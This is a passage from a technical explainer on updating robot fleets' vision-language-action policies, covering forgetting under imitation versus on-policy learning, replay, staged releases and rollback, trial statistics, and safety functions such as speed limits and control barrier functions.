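
Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which also shrinks uploads in federated learning, restricts the form of the update:

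W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is a frozen table of original parameters, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose product is the update. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, rank-32 LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how the model can change, but it does not by itself protect old skills. In Liu, Kim and colleagues' experiments, Pi0 used LoRA in its language and action parts and still had an NBT of 0.56 to 0.70 without replay.

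Freezing the parts that process images and language was not enough to prevent forgetting either. With only its action part trained, GR00T still had an NBT of about 0.75 without replay. LWD freezes the vision-language part during online updates, but it also trains on the robots' own experience, which may matter more.

### Why on-policy learning forgets less

Suppose a robot can grip a carton from the left, the right or the top. Its policy chooses left in 70% of attempts, right in 29% and top in 1%. On new glossy cartons, the left and top grips hold but the right grip slips. If the robot learns by imitating human demonstrations that all use the top grip, it will choose top nearly every time. If it learns by on-policy reinforcement learning, it mostly tries left and right, and the reward teaches it to choose left more often. Both methods produce a policy that works, but imitation changes the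 robot's behaviour far more.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the size of this change:

KL = Σ new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

If the new policy always chooses the top grip, the result is ln(1 / 0.01), or about 4.6. If it always chooses the left grip, the result is ln(1 / 0.70), or about 0.36.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets of its old ones. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts and usually learns from failures as well as successes, and the paper tests which of these keeps the divergence small. On science questions, two on-policy methods performed as well as two offline methods but with much smaller divergence. One of the on-policy methods ignored failures and one of the offline methods used them, so the source of the data mattered, and learning from failures did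 not explain the difference.

This is encouraging for FERT, which copies only the robots' own successes, but less so for learning from human corrections. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) collected demonstrations of recovery in situations where a VLA was uncertain. Training on these alone caused catastrophic forgetting, while replay and EWC traded off learning the recoveries against keeping old behaviour.

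On-policy learning does not always forget less, even in theory. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which behaviour follows bell-shaped curves. If the starting policy has a single peak, meaning one preferred way of acting, imitation can forget less than reinforcement learning. If it has several separate peaks, reinforcement learning can shift one and leave the others in place. The paper argues that the second case is closer to a real language model, and it is probably closer to a robot policy with many skills too.

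Hu and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model on five LIBERO tasks in sequence, using on-policy reinforcement learning and LoRA but no stored data. On the Spatial suite, negative backward transfer, a measure of forgetting, was 0.003 with reinforcement learning and 0.787 with imitation. Success on five other tasks, which the model had never trained on, was 51.5% before training. It rose to 57.1% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.1% after imitation.

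They also conclude that LoRA and a large pretrained model are necessary, but the evidence for this is weaker. Without LoRA, NBT was 0.409 and final success was 7.3%, far below the 56.9% at the start. They used the same learning rate as with LoRA, which may have been too high for training all the parameters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, trained all parameters of another VLA at one-twentieth of that rate, with five stored demonstrations per old task, and measured an NBT of 0.015 to 0.128 on the four LIBERO suites.

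That method, LifeLong-RFT, also allows on-policy learning without moving a robot during training. The policy generates several actions for each recorded observation, and the computer rewards those closest to what a demonstrator did. On four real-world tasks, including hanging up a decorative knot, its NBT was 0.061, compared with 0.183 for ordinary imitation.

Ordinary on-policy learning needs many attempts. Hu and colleagues used 10,240 simulated episodes for each Spatial task, slightly more than the 96-robot fleet completed in its day of packing phones. Like any trial-and-error method, it also requires the robot to succeed sometimes at the start.

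When forgetting is this low, most methods for preventing it do more harm than good. The table shows final success in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where every method used reinforcement learning and LoRA.

| Method | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no remedy | 81.2% | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| EWC | 66.1% | 82.6% | 86.6% |
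| Separate parameters per task | 79.6% | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| Weight merging | 66.0% | 76.6% | 86.2% |
| Joint training on all tasks | 85.8% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

### Four studies that seem to disagree

Four studies from 2026 seem to disagree on whether VLAs hardly forget, forget severely, or hardly forget until the scene changes.

| Study | How the policy learned | Old data | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
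| Liu, Kim and colleagues (March) | Imitation | 20% of each task, or none | Ten per suite, simulated | NBT near 0 with replay, 0.56 to 0.76 without |
| Hu and colleagues (March) | On-policy reinforcement learning, LoRA | None | Five per suite, simulated | NBT between −0.02 and 0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues (May) | Imitation | A store one-fifth the size of one task's data, or none | Five one-armed and five two-armed, real | One-armed score 97.2 with replay, 31.4 without |
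| Ruiz and colleagues (November) | Imitation | 20% of each task | Ten per suite, simulated | NBT near 0 in familiar scenes, 0.16 to 0.48 in altered ones |

The training signal explains the largest conflict between the studies. Liu, Kim and colleagues found severe forgetting when they trained by imitation without stored data, while Hu and colleagues found almost none when they used reinforcement learning, also without stored data. When Hu and colleagues switched to imitation, their policy forgot severely too.

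Hu and colleagues' tasks were also only partly new to the policy. They first trained each base model on some demonstrations from the benchmark and chose tasks that it could already do sometimes. On the LIBERO-10 tasks, average success rose only from 83.0% to 89.8%. Their result is good evidence that a robot can improve existing skills without damaging others, but weaker evidence about learning a skill from scratch.

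*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, by Zhu, Hong and colleagues, studied forgetting on real robot arms. The researchers trained the VLA model π0.5 on tasks such as stacking bowls, folding towels and packing a bag, with 300 to 500 demonstrations each. Scores range from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps. After training on the fifth one-armed task, a policy trained without replay scored 20 on the first task and 0 on the second.

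Imitation without replay seems to cause similar forgetting on real data and in simulation, and replay almost eliminates it in both. Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLAs forget more on real data than simulations had suggested, but their results do not clearly support this. Their measure, like Hu and colleagues', covers only the final policy and leaves out the last task. It gives a loss of 0.81 for one-armed tasks and 0.69 for two-armed tasks. If the last task is also left out of the LIBERO simulation results, their range of 0.56 to 0.76 becomes about 0.62 to 0.84, which includes both of those losses.

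Zhu and colleagues also suspect that VLAs remember simulated tasks because their pretraining data included similar ones. This may help, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Liu, Kim and colleagues found little forgetting in a version of Pi0 pretrained on images and text but no robot data. With 20% replay, its average NBT on three suites was 0.02. Even a version trained from scratch had an NBT of −0.04, though its average success just after learning was only 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the pretrained version. With a large replay store, pretraining mainly helped the model learn, and it mattered more for forgetting when the store was small.

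A more technical objection concerns normalisation. Before training, engineers rescale actions so that typical movements fall within a standard range. Suppose an output of 1 means 10 cm in the carton data and 20 cm in the jar data. If the maker changes the scale between tasks, an output of 0.5 changes from 5 cm to 10 cm and the robot can no longer do the old task properly. Zhu and colleagues point out that earlier simulations, including the two from March, calculated the scale from all tasks in advance. A working fleet has no data on future tasks. In their own tests, keeping the first task's scale throughout worked best, so replay does not depend on having that data, though the first task must include a wide enough range of movement.

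### Remembering the task but not the changed shop

The most worrying result for a fleet comes from Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*. They repeated Liu, Kim and colleagues' experiment with Pi0 and replay, then tested the old tasks in LIBERO-Plus. This benchmark keeps LIBERO's tasks but adds sensor noise or changes the background, lighting, camera position, object layout, robot's starting position or wording of the instruction. The policy had not trained on any of these changes.

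| Suite | Familiar scenes: success after learning | NBT | Altered scenes: success after learning | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Just after learning a task, the policy could often still do it in an altered scene. One or two tasks later, success in altered scenes had often fallen close to zero, while success in the familiar scene stayed high. The LIBERO-10 result is no milder, although it looks that way. With ten tasks and the last one counted as zero, a policy that starts at a success rate of 0.18 and then loses everything has an NBT of only about 0.16.

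Replay may explain part of this pattern. The stored examples all came from familiar scenes, so training corrected errors only in those scenes. Ruiz and colleagues found signs that the policy still held useful information about altered scenes. A simple statistical model trained on the policy's internal features in familiar scenes could not locate objects in altered ones, but a model trained on altered scenes often could. The information remained, but perhaps in a form that the rest of the policy could no longer use.

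These results come from one model and one training run per suite, and a few combinations of task and alteration had only four test scenes. Ruiz and colleagues did not compare the policy with one trained jointly on all ten tasks, and long training on a narrow set of scenes might damage robustness even if all the tasks arrive together. The study also does not cover reinforcement learning, whose better results on unfamiliar tasks give some reason to expect less damage.

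After an update for cartons, the shelf robot might pass its usual jar test but then drop jars in a shop with different shelves.

### Does replay beat training on everything at once?

Joint training, which mixes the full data from all tasks in one run, is normally the target for continual learning. Zhu and colleagues report that replay beat joint training, scoring 97.2 against 82.6 on one-armed tasks and 97.2 against 83.2 on two-armed tasks. If this held generally, a robot maker would do better to add skills one at a time, even if it had kept every recording.

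Both methods in the comparison trained for 24,000 steps. In joint training, each of the five tasks received about 4,800. In the replay run, each task received about 4,000 steps of its own, and the remaining 4,000 went to stored examples. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to conflicts between tasks that the policy has to learn at once.

On the one-armed tasks, nearly all of the gap comes from the button-pressing task, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100. Without that task, joint training averages 94.9 and replay averages 96.5. The two-armed result is stronger because replay led on all five tasks, by 7 to 23 points.

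The jointly trained policy may still have been undertrained. Comparing the methods at equal compute is a fair test of which learns faster, but it doesn't show which is better after enough training. Four thousand steps may have been too few for some tasks, since a policy trained only on folding towels for that long scored 52, while the jointly trained policy scored 92. A longer joint run would have helped to settle the question, but Zhu and colleagues do not report one.

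In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, joint training finished 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points ahead of sequential training. In three experiments with gaps of around five points, sequential training caught up when the researchers doubled the number of episodes on its weakest task. Small differences in how much practice each task gets can therefore determine which method does better. Replay looks like a good substitute for joint training when the budget is limited, but the claim that it is better needs more evidence.

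### Losing the ability to learn

A policy can keep its old skills and still get worse at learning new ones. Dohare and colleagues drew wide attention to this loss of plasticity in 2024, when they reported in *Nature* that standard neural networks trained on long sequences of tasks could end up learning no better than a much simpler network. Their networks were small by current standards and had no broad pretraining.

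Larger models seem to lose the ability to learn new tasks more slowly. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a series of languages and regularly tested how well they could learn Vietnamese. Models of every size eventually got worse at learning it, and doubling the size less than doubled the time before the decline. The decline also appeared when the mixture of languages stayed constant, so prolonged training can cause it even when the task doesn't change.

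*FIRE* (2026) found the same kind of loss in a language model with 0.1 billion parameters, and the loss was worse after longer initial training. A controlled, partial reset of the parameters helped, but a full reset did not because the model lost the benefit of its earlier training.

VLAs with billions of parameters have not yet shown this problem in short task sequences. In Zhu and colleagues' replay runs, the policy learned later tasks about 10 points better on average than separate policies trained on each task alone. Hu and colleagues trained a VLA on 30 tasks in a row and still found high retention. But a fleet that updates weekly would go through more than 50 rounds in a year, and a continuously updated one would go through many more. The experiments with small language models and the short robot experiments don't show whether large VLAs would develop the problem over that many updates.

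RECAP's restarts from the original pretrained model are a sensible precaution here, since any loss of plasticity from earlier rounds cannot build up.

### What to store and what to test again

Some replay is close to essential for a maker that updates its robots by imitation or from human corrections, but the amount can be small. Zhu and colleagues tested different sizes of the store of old episodes on the one-armed tasks. Their rule for dividing the store left 25, two or one episodes per old task in the last stage of training. Average scores on old tasks rose by 1.5 points with 25 episodes and by 0.25 with two, but fell by 9 with one.

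How often training used the store of old episodes mattered more. When 5% of training steps used old episodes, average performance on old tasks fell by 21 points. At 10% it fell by 9, and at 20% it rose by 1.5. At 50% it rose further, but the policy learned new tasks less well. About 20% is a reasonable starting point for similar robots, though the LIBERO experiments drew half of their examples from the store.

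Some skills need a larger share. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, a 20% share did not protect the two-armed ones, apparently because one-armed training suppressed the idle arm's movements. They raised the share to 30% and sampled two-armed episodes twice as often. With these changes, the average loss over ten tasks was 2.7 points.

Storage should rarely be an obstacle for a central operator. A phone-packing episode takes 1.58 GB. At that size, 25 episodes per task would take about 40 GB, or 4 TB for 100 tasks. The operator should store each episode's images, joint readings, instruction and outcome, along with the scale used for its actions.

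Ruiz and colleagues' results suggest choosing these episodes for variety. If all the stored jar episodes come from one bright shop, replay may protect the skill only in scenes like that shop. A fleet has an advantage because its robots already record jars under different lamps, on different shelves and with different gripper pads. Nobody has yet shown that replaying varied episodes prevents the loss of skill in altered scenes, so the maker still has to test for that loss.

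If a household withdraws its recordings, on-policy learning is the most promising alternative. Liu, Kim and colleagues found that Pi0 could relearn a forgotten task in about 6% to 10% of the original training steps, but only by training on that task's full data again, so deleting all the recordings would also rule out this way of recovering the task.

Retesting every old skill in every condition takes a lot of robot time. Testing 20 tasks in eight conditions, with 50 attempts each, requires 8,000 episodes, or nearly six hours of work for the 96-robot fleet. The maker could begin with the skills whose failure would do the most harm, such as handling glass, and those that share movements or objects with the new task. It should also test a few tasks that no recent update has trained, because imitation nearly wiped out the ability to do such tasks in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

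Even before any later training, the most damaging alteration differed between the LIBERO-Plus suites. Changing the robot's starting position did the most damage in Spatial and Object, where success fell to 0.26 and 0.21 respectively. In Goal, reworded instructions (0.25) were about as harmful as a different starting position (0.26), and in LIBERO-10 a moved camera did the most damage (0.09). Changed lighting usually did much less harm. It would therefore be useful to retest the shelf robot with its parking spot slightly changed, the instruction reworded and the camera moved a little, before spending much time on lighting. Each result needs to be compared with the previous policy's result in the same condition, because a low score may come from a weakness that existed before the update.

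## Testing, releasing and limiting an updated policy

The shelf robot's maker now has an update for glossy cartons and a list of old skills to retest. The usual procedure comes from ordinary software. The maker freezes a candidate version, tests it on known cases, runs it alongside the old version without letting it control the robot, releases it to a few robots, and then widens the release, keeping the old version ready to restore. Each step is harder with robots, because one trial takes minutes and a failed one can break something.

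### Freezing the candidate

The learner keeps changing the parameters, so the engineer first copies one set and gives it a version number. Parameters alone do not determine how a robot moves. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a release manifest for robots that handle vials. It lists everything that has to match: the parameters, camera image processing, the units and scale of actions, controller settings, motor firmware and supported hardware revisions. It also ties each robot to its own camera, tool and force-sensor calibration. If new parameters run with an old action scale, a 2 cm correction can become 4 cm.

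Software can check part of this in seconds. *Nautilus* (2026) compares the inputs, action format and control mode that a policy expects with what the robot provides, and can block a run if they are incompatible. Two robots can share a format and still use different scales, so the manifest has to record the scale too. Releasing a policy does not by itself activate it (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026), so the maker can send the file to every robot, check that it arrived intact and switch it on later.

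### The regression suite

A regression is something that the previous version did correctly and the updated version does not. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests run on every candidate, such as the 20 tasks in the retesting example, each attempted 50 times in each of eight conditions. Suppose the old version succeeds 97% of the time in each of the 160 combinations of task and condition, and the engineer flags any combination in which the candidate fails five or more times.

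| Candidate's true success rate | Chance of five or more failures in 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 97% (unchanged) | 1.7% |
| 94% | 18% |
| 80% | 98% |

The suite catches collapses but misses most small declines. It also raises false alarms. With 160 combinations, a candidate as good as the old version has a 93% chance of at least one flag. The engineer can decide beforehand to repeat each flagged combination with 50 new attempts and reject the candidate only if a combination fails again. That lowers the chance of rejecting an equally good candidate to about 4% and still catches 96% of drops to an 80% success rate.

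Detecting a small decline takes far more trials. The earlier figure of 257 episodes to detect a fall from 97% to 94% applies only if the 97% is already known. If the engineer has to measure both versions, achieving the same error rates takes about 590 attempts with each version for every combination.

The suite also has to stay out of the training data. Zhou and colleagues argue for an evaluator that the updating procedure cannot read, train on or modify. If recordings from the suite enter the training pool, later versions may improve on the suite without improving in the shop. Adding tests to the suite means new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, so Zhou and colleagues suggest testing earlier versions again or comparing all versions on a subset that never changes.

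### Running silently beside the old version

In silent running, or shadow mode, the old policy controls the robot while the candidate receives the same images and only records what it would have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after offline tests and simulation and before any release to live equipment.

Silent running exposes the candidate to real lamps, shelves and clutter at almost no physical risk. It can reveal crashes, slow responses and commands beyond a joint's range. An engineer can also use it to find and watch the moments when the two versions disagree most. On the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each one-second plan has 480 numbers, with 16 joint and gripper commands for each of 30 moments. Such a policy starts each plan from random numbers, so before comparing the two versions, the engineer should measure how much the old version's plans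 vary on the same images.

The main limitation of silent running is that the robot never carries out the candidate's actions. If the candidate would have tilted a carton, the next image still shows the carton upright in the old policy's grip. Silent running therefore cannot show whether small errors compound or whether the candidate recovers from its own mistakes. Disagreement with the old policy can also mean that the candidate is better, since a better grip can differ from the old one as much as a worse grip does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives example code that compares the estimated risk of both actions, but the comparison is only as reliable as the model that estimates risk.

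### Releasing to a few robots

A canary release gives the candidate control of a small part of the fleet. This is the first time that customers are exposed to the candidate and that its effects on a real shop can be observed.

Robots still running the old version provide a comparison over the same days. If a delivery of damaged cartons arrives, both groups will do worse, and the engineer will not blame the update. The canary group should include every gripper revision and several kinds of shop, because a better fleet average can hide a regression on one revision. The engineer should also count human assistance and recovery time. *Physical AI* points out that an update can raise task success and still make the deployment worse if its failures take longer to clear up.

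The candidate policy must not change during the trial, or the recorded successes and failures may belong to different policies. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) makes this an explicit requirement by checking that a fingerprint of the deployed system stays the same throughout the canary period.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a cautious form of this step. For a set number of trials, the robot tries the candidate policy before any other on the skills the update was meant to improve. If the candidate fails, the robot falls back on the old policy or a scripted motion. The fallback limits the damage, but it can hide a bad candidate, because the task still succeeds whenever the old policy completes it. A language model therefore also reviews what each use of the candidate achieved.

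*RoboLineage* (2026) provides four options for what to do next: deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data. Its software writes a recommendation that lists the evidence, the remaining risks and the version to roll back to, and a human operator confirms the decision.

### Keeping a way back

Rollback can only start after the new version has done something wrong, so, as *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) notes, only a check before deployment can stop a bad version from being used at all. The paper tested both methods by deliberately inserting worsened versions of a robot skill into an updating system. One arrangement checked candidates on held-out tests before deployment. Another deployed every candidate and rolled back if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

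A rule based on recent versions also misses slow decline. If every update makes performance 5% worse, each version is only about 10% below the median of the previous three, so the 15% rule never triggers. After 13 updates, performance has nearly halved. The engineer should also compare each candidate with a fixed older version.

Rolling back to an earlier policy can be dangerous if the hardware has changed since. Suppose version 12 learned to squeeze hard because the gripper pads were worn. The maker then fits new pads and releases version 13, which squeezes less. If version 13 has an unrelated fault and the maker restores version 12, the robot will squeeze hard with the new pads and may crack glass jars. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that a learned fix may stop working once someone replaces the gripper.

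The maker therefore has to restore a tested combination of software and hardware, not just an old policy file. *Physical AI* recommends checking calibration and running a physical acceptance test before the robot returns to work. After every hardware change, the engineer should retest the rollback version on the new parts. If no earlier version is compatible, the maker has to restrict the robot's tasks or stop it.

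Other software may also have adapted to the version the maker withdraws. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, the robot's planner keeps notes on when to use the learned policy, and the system rewrites these notes after every adoption or reversal. Similarly, if the learner keeps its current parameters and the recordings from the bad version, the next update may bring the fault back.

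### How many trials a claim needs

The 96-robot phone-packing policy succeeded in 118 of 120 tests. The 95% interval for its success rate is about 94.1% to 99.5%, which corresponds to a failure rate between roughly one in 200 and one in 17.

Even this interval assumes that the 120 tests represent the fleet. They came from two robots, each of which succeeded in 59 of 60 attempts. Robots running the same policy can perform very differently. An earlier policy in the same project, trained with interventions on eight robots, charged a phone in 43 of 60 attempts on one test robot and 28 of 60 on the other. Sixty more attempts on the same two robots would narrow the calculated interval without showing how the other robots behave.

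For harmful failures, the maker hopes to see none at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a policy completes n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence is about 3 / n, the rate at which such a run would have a 5% chance of occurring. For 120 failure-free trials, that is about 2.5%, or one failure in 40. To support a claim of at most one harmful failure in 10,000 trials, the maker needs about 30,000 trials without one. The 96-robot fleet completed 9,834 episodes in a day, so it would need about three days. If one harmful failure occurs, the maker needs about 47,000 trials in total.

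A good policy can fail such a test. If its true rate is one harmful failure in 100,000 trials, a tenth of the claimed rate, it still has a 26% chance of at least one harmful failure in 30,000 trials.

The table uses the same rule to show what each stage of a release can support, assuming 102 episodes per robot per day and no harmful failures.

| Stage | Failure-free episodes so far | Harmful failure rate ruled out |
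|---|---|---|
| 4 robots for one day | 410 | More than 1 in 140 |
| Then 16 robots for two days | 3,700 | More than 1 in 1,200 |
| Then 96 robots for three days | 33,000 | More than 1 in 11,000 |

An update that causes harm once in 1,000 episodes has only a 34% chance of doing so during the first stage, but a 97% chance by the end of the second. An update that causes harm once in 10,000 episodes will probably reach the whole fleet before anyone notices the harm.

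### Updates arrive faster than tests

An online learner releases new versions far more often than every three days. Wang and colleagues send new parameters to their fleet every 50 training steps. If a step took two seconds, a new version would appear every 100 seconds. In the time the 96-robot fleet took to run 30,000 test episodes on one version, the learner would release about 750 new ones. Each version would control the fleet for only about 40 episodes, and 40 episodes without a failure rule out only failure rates above 7%.

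The maker cannot solve this by testing one version and trusting the same procedure to produce other good ones. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) compares a policy before and after reinforcement learning on hundreds of simulated episodes. It notes that its confidence intervals apply only to the trained versions it tested, not to variation between training runs.

The maker therefore cannot test every update to the standard of one in 10,000. It can batch updates, for example into one tested release a month. Three days of testing would take about a seventh of the fleet's working time, unless the test episodes also do useful work.

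Batching updates allows enough testing for ordinary reliability, but not for serious harm. At one harmful failure in 10,000 episodes, the 96-robot fleet would have about one every day, which might be tolerable for crushed cartons but not for injuries. To support a claim of at most one harmful failure in a given period, the fleet has to run without one for about three times as long. A claim of at most one injury a year would therefore take about three years of testing. Even if the maker updates the learned policy only once a month, protection against injury has to come from something other than trials of that policy.

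### Getting more from each trial

Sequential tests can help detect drift. They also work well for comparing two versions of a policy, because the engineer can stop as soon as the results are clear. The test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) used up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed. Their method keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, it calculates

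new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

The setting ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the method chooses it from earlier results. With ξ = 0.5, the evidence is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old one does. If the new policy is no better, the evidence does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The engineer can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as the evidence reaches 20, which takes at least eight pairs in this example.

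Snyder and colleagues applied the method to existing robot data from five tasks that allowed up to 500 trials. Sequential testing needed 376 trials when each trial counted only as a success or failure, and 286 when trials could earn partial credit. No method distinguished between the policies on the bike rotor task.

Release engineers often want to show that an update is not much worse than the current version, rather than that it is better. The same method works for this if they add a margin, such as 0.03, to every score difference. With that margin, the test would need roughly 430 pairs per task if both versions succeed 97% of the time.

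The guarantee requires independent trials under stable conditions. If the old policy runs in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, any difference in their results may be due to the change in light. A drawback of partial credit is that a robot scores well even if it completes five of six steps and then drops the jar.

Sequential testing can reject a dangerous policy early, but a safe policy still has to complete about 30,000 trials to test for rare harm, because each trial without harm adds very little evidence.

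Simulation can run 30,000 trials overnight, but these test the policy in a simulated shop, which may differ from the real one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses learned simulators, which predict what follows an action. The value of a simulated test depends on how independent the simulator is of the policy and how well it covers the conditions the robot will meet. If the maker trains both on the same recordings and these contain no wet floors, the simulator may predict that the policy will succeed on a wet floor when it would fail.

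Some methods use real trials to correct estimates from simulation. Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of 10,000 simulated scenes. An engineer recreates 100 of those scenes with a real robot, and its success rate is three percentage points lower than in the simulated versions of the same scenes, so the corrected estimate is 95%. The accuracy of that estimate depends mainly on the 100 paired trials. If simulation and reality disagree in five of them, this simple correction is no more precise than using the 100 real results alone. To be more precise, the simulator has to predict which individual attempts fail, which is hardest for rare accidents.

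Engineers can also reuse evidence from the previous version. If version 12 completed 30,000 clean trials, they might count each as half a trial for version 13, which would then need only 15,000 of its own. This assumes that the two versions fail in similar ways, which the calculation cannot check. If version 13 does harm once in 10,000 trials, it has a 22% chance of passing the shorter test, compared with 5% for the full one. Forgetting makes the assumption risky, since an update for cartons can ruin a robot's handling of jars. Evidence about brakes and emergency stops is easier to reuse, as long as the update changes neither them nor the loads they handle.

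### Safety functions outside the policy

A safety function works the same way whichever version of the policy is running. Speed limits are the simplest kind. A robot travels further before it stops if it moves faster:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

An arm moving at 1 m/s needs 20 cm to stop if it reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². At 0.5 m/s it needs 7.5 cm. Halving the speed also cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter. A force limit stops the arm if it presses too hard against something, but only after contact, so the robot still needs a speed limit to soften the initial impact.

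Another approach pairs the policy with a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify. The policy normally controls the robot, while a monitor checks whether the backup could still bring it to a safe state. If that is about to become impossible, the backup takes over. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross, and the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds. The arm needs 20 cm to stop and can travel 5 cm between checks, so the backup has to take over at least 25 cm before the line. The maker can change the policy without verifying the backup again, as long as the robot's body, load and sensors still match the assumptions used in the original verification.

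The backup cannot always just stop the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that stopping can itself be dangerous if a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. A humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall. If a robot's confidence drops while it is holding a jar, it should keep its gripper closed.

A control barrier function corrects actions more gradually. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The robot may approach the boundary only at a speed in proportion to h:

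rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

Suppose an arm moves straight towards a person and must stay at least 0.2 m away. Then h is the distance minus 0.2. If the person stands still, h falls at the arm's approach speed, so the rule becomes

approach speed ≤ γ × (distance − 0.2)

The constant γ sets how cautious the rule is. The table uses γ = 2 per second and a policy that always commands 0.8 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Highest allowed speed | Speed the arm receives |
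|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.2 m | 0 | 0 |

The rule does not change the policy's commanded speed when the arm is far from the person. When the arm is closer, the rule selects the allowed speed nearest to the commanded one. The arm slows as it approaches and never crosses the 0.2 m boundary, however bad the policy is.

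That guarantee depends on several assumptions. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the allowed speed falls by 0.5 m/s. At a distance of 0.4 m it becomes −0.1 m/s, so the arm has to back away, and if a shelf blocks it, the guarantee fails. The arm must also brake hard enough to follow the rule. At 1 m/s this requires a deceleration of 2 m/s², which a heavy load or a worn brake may prevent. The distance sensor also has to detect the person. Drift can therefore weaken a safety function without any change to the policy, so the maker has to keep testing brakes and sensors too.

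The engineer should count how often the safety functions intervene with each version, because the success rate does not show this. An updated policy may pack shelves as well as before while triggering the speed limit twice as often.

### What these limits cannot catch

A robot can injure someone while obeying its speed limit, force limit and barrier function. For example, Wang and colleagues trained their robots to brew tea with hot water, among other tasks. If a child reaches for the cup while the robot is pouring, the water can burn the child even though the arm moves slowly, presses on nothing and stays inside its permitted area.

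*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* explains that whether an action is acceptable depends on the situation, since the same command can have different consequences, and that a dependable controller cannot determine whether a goal is appropriate. For example, a shop robot could keep every movement within limits while gently placing a jar half over the edge of a shelf, and the jar might fall an hour later.

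The maker can add a rule that forbids pouring when a hand is near the cup. But the robot then needs software that recognises hands through steam, in poor light and behind a kettle. That software is probably also a learned model, so it needs its own trials, and its misses may be rare and hard to measure. It should also have a separate release process, because one bad batch of data can damage both the policy and the hand detector if the same update changes them.

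Removing the hazard is often more reliable. The pouring robot can use a closed container or cooler water, or pour only behind a barrier. The shelf robot can leave glass jars to staff, or place them only on low shelves with a raised edge.

### One bad update on every robot

Separate faults usually affect a few robots at a time. On the day when 96 robots packed phones, the researchers compared the fleet's output in the ten minutes before and after each of 14 fault events. Output after a typical event was 99% of what it had been before, and it never fell below 88%. However, their model of how faults affect larger fleets leaves out shared failures, such as a fault in the cloud service that computes every robot's actions.

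A shared update can also make many robots fail at once. Suppose each of 96 robots has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault on a given day. On average about one robot fails, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is below one in ten million. Suppose instead that an update sent to all 96 has a 1% chance of causing a serious fault in every robot. The average number of failures is the same, but now all 96 robots have a 1% chance of failing together. Ten remote supervisors can handle the usual one or two faulty robots, but not 96.

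The damage also builds up quickly. If a bad update breaks a jar in one episode out of five, a fleet that completes 24 episodes a minute breaks about 48 jars in ten minutes, whereas four canary robots would break about two.

Sharing has an equally large benefit, because one fix also reaches every robot. Suppose the current policy does harm once in 1,000 episodes, and an update removes the problem. Under the staged schedule, most robots keep the old policy for three more days, which results in about 26 harmful failures across the fleet. But if an update does harm in 5% of episodes and staff take a day to trace the cause, releasing it to every robot at once results in about 490 harmful failures, compared with about 30 under the staged schedule. With these numbers, staging prevents more harm than it causes if more than about one update in 20 is that bad. A maker with very reliable updates, or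 a very dangerous fault to fix, could reasonably release updates faster.

The maker can often avoid this choice by sending a restriction first. If the robots are cracking jars, an instruction to stop handling jars can reach the whole fleet within minutes, and staff can shelve the jars while the new policy goes through its stages. Restrictions need some testing too, since a robot that stops mid-task may block an aisle, but a simple restriction is much easier to check than billions of changed parameters.

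Keeping some robots in every shop on the previous version for a while also helps, because a bad update then leaves part of the fleet working. If each robot also stores the previous version, the updated robots can return to it even when the network is down, as long as their hardware still matches it.

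## When an update needs new safety approval

The glossy-carton update has passed the maker's own tests, but whether the maker may install it in a shop also depends on what the January approval covered. For many robots, the maker gave that approval itself.

### What an approval covers

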